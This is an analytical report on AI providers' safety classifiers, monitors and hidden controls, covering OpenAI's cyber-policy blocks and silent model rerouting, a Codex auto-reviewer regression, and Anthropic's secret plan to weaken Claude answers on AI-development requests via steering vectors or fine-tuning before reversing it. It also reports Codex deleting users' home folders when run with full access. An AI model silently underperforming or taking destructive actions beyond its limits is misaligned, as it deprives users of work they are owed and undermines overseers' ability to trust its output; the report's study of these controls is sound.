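*Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a current OpenAI help page for ChatGPT, Codex and the company's other services, says that an extra automated check can make a response take longer than usual. The response continues after the check if OpenAI can provide it safely. Otherwise, the user may not receive it. The page doesn't mention switching to a weaker model, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped rerouting requests.

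OpenAI adds that seeing the notice does not by itself mean the user has broken its rules, which is useful to know given how many of the monitor's flags may be wrong. Someone whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can contact support with the exact safety message, the model, the time and time zone, and the request ID if there is one. Those details let staff find the event in OpenAI's records. In February, a user had to turn on detailed logging to learn that there was an event to report.

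OpenAI kept changing its explanations of safety blocks. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, records that Codex version 0.166.0 added "clearer safety-block explanations" on 29 October.

### Errors for companies that build on the models

OpenAI took a different approach with its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex at launch. Under OpenAI's later plan, if a customer's suspicious activity exceeded certain thresholds, the company could temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests would fail with the error code `cyber_policy`.

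That code was still in use in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* described the safeguards for newer models. The code identifies the control but not the request that triggered it. After OpenAI withdraws access, even a harmless request fails with the same code. A developer who examines only the failed request may conclude that the classifier is far too sensitive, when the flagged activity actually happened earlier or came from someone else.

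If a company sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can withdraw access from one person, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's behaviour. A customer who believes the restriction is a mistake can ask support to lift it before the end of a seven-day period.

OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less stored traffic to review later. The resulting error can arrive partway through a response, after the customer's program has received some of the text. The program needs to discard the incomplete answer or mark it as incomplete, or it may pass on part of a file as if it were finished.

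### What a developer can learn from each response

Suppose that a company's program asks a model to review new code every night. One night, the classifier flags a harmless request.

If the API returns `cyber_policy`, the program can record the code, leave that review unfinished and alert an engineer. The interruption may be serious, particularly if the whole organisation has lost access, but the failure is nearly clean because the engineer knows which control to ask about.

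A delay is easier to mistake for a technical fault. Say the review normally takes 15 seconds, the safety check adds 20, and the program stops waiting after 30. The program records a timeout, as it would for a network fault. If it automatically tries again, the new request may go through the same check and time out too. An on-screen notice helps a person who is watching, but an unattended program needs the same information in machine-readable form.

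The main advantage of substitution is that the program keeps running. A weaker review is often better than none, and a user whose request was flagged by mistake still gets some help. The drawback is that the program receives a complete answer with no error, so it carries on. If GPT-5.2 misses a fault that GPT-5.3-Codex would have caught, the company may discover the fault weeks later and blame the newer model. According to Vaughan, the API's response logs named the model that had answered, but a program can detect the substitution this way only if its author wrote it to compare that name with the model requested.

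Silent substitution can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the new model solves 80% of a company's security tasks and the fallback model solves 60%. If OpenAI reroutes half the tasks, the company measures a success rate of 70% and underestimates the new model by ten percentage points. The new model's results on other tasks would be unaffected, so the company could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was poor at security.

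The logs named the substitute model, so an explicit error or notice would have told attackers little they couldn't already find out. The argument for keeping the switch quiet, that an error tells attackers when they have triggered the monitor, is therefore weak here. Attackers probing the system had every reason to check the logs, but ordinary customers usually didn't, so the silence mainly hid the control from people it wasn't meant to stop. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it sent some flagged requests to a fallback model from its Opus series.

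Codex users had already complained about falling quality in 2025, and OpenAI had investigated. After a silent switch to another model, customers have more reason to suspect it has happened again whenever quality drops, whatever the real cause. A complete record of which model produced each answer would let OpenAI and its customers quickly rule out rerouting.

### Verified access

OpenAI launched its identity-verification programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme lets security professionals do legitimate work that the monitor would otherwise restrict. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. In its overview of the programme, OpenAI says it aims to reduce "unnecessary friction" for authorised defensive work.

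Verification doesn't switch off every safeguard. Approval for Blue applies to a specific person or service, workspace or project, model, and product. Red requires separate approval. In the Codex app, users with access must also turn on Daybreak, which is off by default. A verified professional who forgets to do this gets the same refusals as an unverified user and may assume that verification has failed. OpenAI's troubleshooting page therefore asks users to check their eligibility, project and access route before contacting support.

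The visible switch has an advantage over background approval because users can see which rules apply to a request. But the programme mainly helps people who know they do security work. A programmer repairing an ordinary login page may never think to apply, and would benefit more from a clear notice and a way to report mistakes.

### The reviewer update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has another control that can interrupt Codex, and in July 2026 an update to it went wrong. By default, Codex works in a sandbox that blocks network access and lets it change files only in the user's project. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option in which a separate AI agent reviews these requests instead of the user, with no change to the sandbox.

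OpenAI can change the reviewer's decisions by editing the written instructions it follows. OpenAI edited them in version 0.144.0 of Codex, released on 9 July. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the old policy, along with the previous request format and tool behaviour. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes the reason given in the release note, "rolling back a prompting regression", which means that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse.

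The note doesn't specify whether the reviewer had begun to block harmless actions or to approve dangerous ones. Unnecessary refusals hold up work and lead users to complain, while unwise approvals make Codex seem to run more smoothly. A user who updated on 9 July and then ran into refusals could compare version numbers and read the release notes. But OpenAI can change a classifier on its servers without updating the user's software, which makes it harder for users to connect a sudden change in behaviour with the classifier.

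OpenAI kept the control and restored the earlier reviewer. Fixing it within four days gave users less reason to turn the reviewer off and leave it off. OpenAI continued to develop the reviewer, and the notes for version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, list several changes to how it works.

Working without these protections was also risky. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI discussed a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The deletions happened most often when people had given Codex full access without the sandbox or automatic reviewer. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder to use a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

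The reports don't show how much safer the reviewer makes Codex, because Sottiaux didn't say how many people worked with and without it. The sandbox alone should have prevented most such deletions, since it keeps Codex from changing files outside the project. People who tire of constant approval requests can use the reviewer to keep the sandbox without answering each request themselves. This helps only if the reviewer's decisions are good enough that they don't choose full access instead.

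## Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development requests

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a control that would make its new model, Claude Fable 5, give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. When OpenAI silently switched a programmer to GPT-5.2, the model that had answered was still named in the log. Anthropic's control would leave no such trace, because the weaker answers would come under Fable 5's own name. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days but kept the control.

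### Three visible limits and a hidden one

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. In April the company had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic was now relying on Fable's safeguards to make a general release safe enough.

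Classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. If a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch post, in which Anthropic promised to tell users about every such switch and said that more than 95% of Fable sessions had none.

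The launch post left out a fourth subject. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic wrote that Fable would also be less effective at "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and machine learning chip design. Fable would not pass these requests to Opus, and the user would see no notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, including Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

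Anthropic had at least disclosed the policy, which Apple failed to do when it capped iPhone performance. But people can't tell when a control acts just from knowing that it exists. A customer who read only the launch post would reasonably have assumed that every limit came with a notice.

### Weakening an answer from the inside

Anthropic named three methods that it might use, without explaining how it would apply them.

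Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The operator's software can rewrite a request or add instructions to it, such as to keep the answer general, while the user still sees the original wording.

A steering vector changes the model's calculations as it runs. At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers, *h*, represents the text so far. Researchers can find a direction *v* in these numbers that goes with a particular trait, often by comparing the numbers that two contrasting sets of text produce. The software then replaces *h* with

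*h* + α*v*,

where α sets how strongly, and in which direction, to push. A suitable *v* might make the model less inclined to go into technical detail, although neither the prompt nor the model's stored parameters have changed.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a finished model further but adjusts only a small number of parameters. In a common version, the trainer leaves a large table of parameters, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An operator can store this small addition separately and apply it only to flagged requests.

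With any of these methods, the user would receive a complete response labeled Fable 5, with no error. Reading the log, which is how a Hacker News user caught OpenAI's switch, would reveal nothing unusual.

Tampering with a model's reasoning can also do more damage than its developer intends. According to the system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic called apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard. These findings are only indirect evidence about the model's answers and don't show how much worse the answers became.

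### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic said it imposed the limit because Claude might help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. The company later added a national-security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards stopped foreign adversaries from, for example, using Claude to optimise their chips.

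Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. The limit would therefore hold back everyone except the leader, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. This is a good argument against the limit as a way to slow AI development overall, but a weaker one against Anthropic's narrower aim of not helping careless developers. However, the safeguard selected requests by subject, not by the developer's safety record, so a careful competitor would have received the same weakened answers as a reckless one.

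Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy only when it reversed the policy, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People trying to evade a visible safeguard can see whether an attempt has worked, so the safeguard has to withstand repeated probing. Anthropic said that making visible safeguards robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower range of requests, which let the company release Fable quickly and with very few false positives.

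That is a real advantage, because a safeguard that has to withstand probing needs a margin around the dangerous subject, and some harmless requests fall inside it. With Fable's visible classifiers, that margin could be very wide. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the request was moved to Opus 4.8. Judged only by how many harmless requests it weakened, the hidden safeguard might well have been better for users.

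*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* questions this argument. If silence makes a safeguard harder to evade, why didn't Anthropic use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous? Most likely, its visible classifiers for those subjects were ready. Anthropic said in the launch post that it had spent months improving its safeguards and had deliberately tuned them to be cautious. It apparently kept the AI development safeguard secret to make up for a classifier that was not yet robust enough to be visible. Anthropic could instead have delayed Fable or accepted more false positives for a while, and it chose the latter the day after the launch.

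### What users could not report or rule out

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day. Ready, who develops a small travel website, explained that even this business trained its own models to search and rank results. If Claude gave bad advice about one of these models, Ready could not tell whether Claude had misunderstood the question, the problem had no solution, or the hidden limit had applied. A travel website is not frontier AI development, so an accurate classifier would not have applied the limit, but Ready could not check whether the classifier was accurate.

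The secrecy would also have made the classifier harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's earlier safeguards often flagged harmless requests, and that users' complaints helped the company improve them. Users can't complain about a flag they never see. The limit could also have spread to more subjects while outsiders noticed only a general decline in quality. Anthropic could still have studied its own records, but they wouldn't show which flags were mistakes. Somebody has to check the flags, and the person who made the request is often best placed to do it.

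Hidden limits can also spoil experiments. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to code two methods of training a model and then compares the results. If the safeguard weakens the code for only one method, that method does worse, and the researcher may abandon a good idea. Running the same code again would give the same misleading result. Understanding AI reports that critics also worried about harm to academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research.

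Safety researchers had particular reason to worry, because many methods for making models safer involve changing how the models are trained. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many friends in the field in the day after the launch. Almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the limit, and they were very reluctant to use Fable, so the limit was discouraging safety work that it may not have applied to.

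Some critics went further and accused Anthropic of sabotage. The company had said that Claude would give weaker answers but still respond helpfully, and it had not said that Claude would plant errors. But a user who receives code that runs badly can't tell from the code whether Claude gave a weaker answer or planted an error.

The secrecy also damaged trust in Anthropic's motives, much as Apple's had. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made a similar point on Interconnects. He found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research requests weren't handled the same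 way. To him, the inconsistency made the fourth limit look like a way to protect Anthropic's market position.

### How often the safeguard was to blame

Anthropic's estimates allow a rough calculation with the blame formula from the start of the report. The safeguard touches a share *f* = 0.03% of requests. Assume that it spoils every answer it touches, so *d* = 1, and that *b* = 5% of the other answers are bad for ordinary reasons, such as a hard problem, a vague prompt or a bug of the kind that had lowered Claude's quality before. Out of a million requests, the safeguard spoils 300, while about 49,985 others go wrong anyway. The safeguard accounts for

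300 / (300 + 49,985) ≈ 0.6%

of the bad answers. A typical user who blamed it would almost always be wrong.

But Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from a few organisations. If 0.1% of organisations are affected and they send an average volume of requests, they account for 0.1% of all traffic, and the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. Out of 1,000 requests from such an organisation, the safeguard would spoil the answers to 300, and other causes would spoil 35 of the remaining 700. The safeguard would therefore cause about 90% of the bad answers.

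The second figure depends heavily on how much the affected organisations use Claude. AI developers probably use it heavily, and if they send ten times the average volume of requests, the safeguard affects only 3% of their requests but accounts for about 38% of their bad answers. Both calculations also count every weakened answer as bad, though some may still have been good enough.

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the safeguard affected their own organisation, even knowing that it affected only 0.03% of traffic. It caused none of the bad answers at most organisations, but may have caused nearly all of them at a few. Users working on machine learning therefore had reason to suspect it whether or not they were affected. A notice on each affected answer would have told them when the safeguard was responsible.

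### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised in a statement to Fortune and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the changes at the front.

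By default, Anthropic's API blocks flagged requests to Claude and returns a reason for the refusal, with a machine-readable category. Developers can write their own fallback or have Anthropic's servers automatically send flagged requests to another model, in which case the response records the switch. Anthropic's refusal reason is more informative than OpenAI's `cyber_policy` code because it is returned for the request that triggered it, while OpenAI's code can appear on a harmless request because of something that happened earlier.

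The spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, which follows from the company's argument that visible safeguards need a wider margin. In the revised system card, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later. The revised description of the safeguard no longer includes the 0.03% estimate.

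One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon encountered the visible version of such a safeguard. Fable was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Opus 4.8 took over. The reader wrote that the work was of high quality and that only the notice revealed the switch. This was probably a false positive, and it did the user little harm. It also shows that a user can learn little about such a switch from the answer alone.

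The extra false positives from a visible classifier seem acceptable. If it flagged ten times as many requests as the hidden one, it would still flag only three in a thousand. Those users would get an answer from a good model and would know why the model had changed. Everyone else could stop wondering whether Fable was being limited without their knowledge.

### What fallback costs on benchmarks

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores is an unusually direct way to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. The system card includes results for both on several programming tests. The system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, adds another.

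| Test | Mythos, without the extra safeguards | Fable, with them | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (version 5.1 of Mythos and Fable) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |

On the two SWE-bench tests, which involve repairing real software, the safeguards had almost no effect on performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a command line, they removed most of the new model's lead. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 percentage points, while Fable 5 beat it by only 1.6. A classifier interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them.

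Fable's score fell by 3.7 points, more than the fallback rate alone would explain. If the interrupted trials had lost only the average difference between the two models, the score would have fallen by about 1.1 points (20.9% of the 5.3-point difference). If the safeguards didn't affect the uninterrupted trials, the success rate of the interrupted ones must have dropped by about 18 points.

Mythos may have had its greatest advantage on the flagged tasks, or Opus may have done worse because it had to take over half-finished work. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each model made only 445 attempts. The changelog for the revised system card lists no change to this test, so the interruptions presumably came from the safeguards visible from the start, not from the limit on AI development.

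Independent evaluators had more trouble, because Anthropic did not give the public access to Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how they tried to score a model when another model sometimes did its tasks. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, found that Fable fell back to another model on about 8% of tasks and published a blended score.

Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's overall score was only slightly lower in the second set, at 74.92% compared with 75.14%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The first set overstates what Fable itself contributed. The second counts questions that Fable never got to answer as mistakes, which could make Fable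 look bad at science to someone who saw only those scores.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had to use its logs to find switches from Fable to Opus, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each one as a separate event and not in the answer. The success rate was 22.8% on tasks where Fable did all the work and 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of switching.

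*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. That is true of the subjects the classifiers block. On other subjects, evaluators who knew where to look could identify the answers Fable had produced itself. They could not have done this under the original limit on AI development, because weakened answers would not have been marked in any log. A low score on those tasks would have looked like a lack of ability.

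### The safeguards after June

Users had little time to try the new arrangement. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. Both models were available again by 1 July. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the evasion technique that prompted the directive in more than 99% of cases.

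Anthropic then began to narrow some of the visible safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The product page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists this change among the main announcements for the series. If the biology safeguard had been hidden, users would not have known how often it interfered with their work, and Anthropic would have been under less pressure to fix it.

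Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a similar adjustment for cybersecurity. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

The limit on AI development also remained, but blocked requests now fell back to another model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards on, blocked requests about AI research and development or biology went to Opus 5, and those about cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8.

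In these tests, fallback also slightly worsened several measures of the system's behavior. The substitute model was somewhat more willing to do things it shouldn't, but less capable of giving dangerous help. Someone who missed the notice could therefore blame Fable 5.1 for something an Opus model did.

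## Quality complaints blamed on deliberate throttling

Months before Anthropic announced its hidden limits on AI development requests, many Claude users believed that the company was making its models worse on purpose. They usually suspected it of saving computing power. Answers had got worse, but Anthropic traced the decline in 2025 to server bugs and another in 2026 to changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex and found several small faults, but it missed a security control that was slowing some users' programs.

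### Three bugs in one month

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first bug appeared on 5 August 2025. It sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more, and in the worst hour of 31 August the share reached 16%.

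The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Suppose that everyone sends 100 messages and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted. If each message were routed independently, about 55% of users would have at least one misrouted. If the routing were perfectly sticky, only one user in 125 would be affected, but all of that user's messages would be misrouted. The real pattern was between the two, with about 30% of Claude Code users during the period having at least one message misrouted and some having far more. On Google's cloud, less than 0.0004% of requests to the same model were misrouted.

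The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty setting on its TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

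The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks from the most likely ones. To find those quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. With certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

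A workaround that Anthropic's engineers added in December 2024 for a different problem had hidden this compiler fault. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes ranked different tokens first, and tokens went missing. On 26 August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

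### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared. It removed the faulty token selection from one model the same day, but didn't remove it from Claude Opus 3 until 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. Anthropic also removed it from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had never reproduced the bug there.

Anthropic's evaluations, the standard sets of tasks on which it scores its models, had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. If a model passes 80% of its test tasks and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers, the pass rate falls to about 79.4%. The company would need about 32,000 tasks in each of two independent runs for that drop to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. Even that assumes the test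 requests go through the same faulty routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one piece of code. The criticism is fair for the compiler fault, because a unit test can check whether the most likely token is still on the list and give a yes or no, while an evaluation gives a score that varies by chance. But the test would have caught this bug only if it was run at the batch sizes that triggered it.

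One of Anthropic's own privacy controls also slowed the search. It limits when engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly those that nobody has reported as feedback, so the engineers could not simply pull up a sample of bad answers and look for what they had in common. Anthropic did not estimate how many days this added. It kept the restriction and promised better tools for investigating the conversations that users do report. That seems the right choice, though it leaves the company dependent on users reporting problems.

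Complaints alone were not enough to identify the causes, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different machines. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

On 9 September, Anthropic announced in its incident report *Model output quality* (2025) that it had resolved two bugs, and it denied ever intentionally degrading quality because of demand. But it did not finish installing the routing fix on its own platform until 16 September. Users who read that the problem was over but still got bad answers had some reason to doubt the denial as well.

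In its full account on 17 September, Anthropic repeated that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This time it included dates, rates for each platform and code that reproduced the compiler fault. It had also given the code to the compiler's engineers at Google. Outsiders could check parts of this account, but it does not rule out other causes.

### Three changes to Claude Code

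Complaints about Claude Code began again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced them to three product changes. The models and the API had not changed.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
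| Clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition, no figure |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. It explained the change in a message inside the program, and later added startup notices and an effort selector. Most users stayed on medium, and many, perhaps having forgotten the notices, complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent.

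The second change concerned the record of Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. The repeated clearing also prevented the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

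This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's everyday use of the tool, and finding its cause took more than a week. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version missed it.

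The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Random variation can easily hide a loss of that size. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, each run would need about 1,500 tasks to give a clear result by the standard used above.

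Some outside figures were much larger. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, and may reflect several of the changes at once, so it does not contradict the 3% figure. But it suggests that the evaluation captured only part of what users experienced.

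### The suspicion of rationing

Many users thought the real cause was a shortage of computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had suffered outages and lowered usage limits at peak hours. The company told her that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, but the problems in Claude Code had "specific technical causes". She also reports that Anthropic's first replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, which made the later explanation harder to believe.

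The most detailed argument that Anthropic was rationing Claude's thinking came from Laurenzo, an AI executive at AMD. VibeCodeHQ reports that in Laurenzo's analysis, the depth of thinking began to vary by the hour and was lowest at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time, when American internet use is heavy. Laurenzo took this as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting the depth to the load. The variation appeared after Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's thinking. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display and made responses faster. If so, the saved transcripts omitted thinking that had taken place and were poor evidence of how much the model had done. The variation may also reflect people bringing different tasks at different hours. But users' suspicion was understandable, because Anthropic had hidden the most direct evidence from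 most of them.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, points out that a weaker Claude Code used less computing power, which was convenient for Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to eightyfold. That week the company rented a data centre with more than 220,000 processors, doubled one of Claude Code's usage limits and stopped lowering limits at peak hours.

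The timing suggests that the capacity shortage explains the limits better than it explains the loss of quality. Anthropic had restored the higher effort on 7 April and undone the other changes by 20 April, weeks before it announced the new data centre. If it had weakened Claude to cope with the shortage, it would more likely have waited. The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning also made the servers reprocess more text, so it is unlikely to have been a way to save capacity.

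Still, the users were partly right. All three changes were meant to reduce waiting, processing or output, and the first deliberately gave up a little quality to do so. Anthropic's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is compatible with this because the model itself stayed the same, but users were judging the whole product. Less than seven weeks later, the company announced the hidden limits on AI development requests, so it could no longer give that assurance without an exception.

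### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced the same kind of complaint after it released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a customer who had written over 300,000 lines of code with the tool in August complained that they now couldn't isolate one persistent bug. OpenAI's usage figures showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week.

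*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the results on 31 October. The team had changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact machine that handled it. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, to reduce the possible sources of a fault. They also tested each type of hardware and compared versions of Codex.

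They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and took it out of service. Another fault could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A more common problem was compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Quality fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions included one. Users also complained that tasks took longer, although measured response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks and waiting longer each time.

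None of this explained a steady decline. Tibo candidly wrote that the team had found no "conclusive large issue" and attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used Codex. However, the team had missed something in its search.

In January 2026, a developer found a security measure that could slow down software launched by Codex. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, recounts that OpenAI had added it to the version released on 1 October. Before Codex's main program started, the measure deleted settings that tell the operating system where to find shared libraries, the ready-made code that many programs use. An attacker can misuse these settings to make a program load malicious code, but some scientific and graphics software needs them to find its fast libraries. When Codex launched such software, the software could fall back on slower libraries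 or do all its work on the main processor, with no warning that anything was missing.

A matrix multiplication test took about eleven times as long with the control as without it (2.71 seconds versus 0.239). The developer also claims slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some GPU work. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed only that the slowdown could exceed tenfold, and thanked the developer for investigating.

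This slowdown was fully silent, and it had been in place for at least three versions when OpenAI's team compared versions from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of quality. The test machines presumably did not depend on the deleted settings. The control cannot explain most of the complaints, because it slowed only certain programs and did not affect the model. But it does show why failing to find one large cause is weak evidence that no control is involved.

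OpenAI removed the measure from Codex the day after the developer reported it. In the description of the fix, an engineer wrote that the company had added the measure as a sensible precaution, not because of any known security problem. OpenAI kept the measure in a separate component that passes requests to the API.

### Telling a bug, a cost saving and a safety control apart

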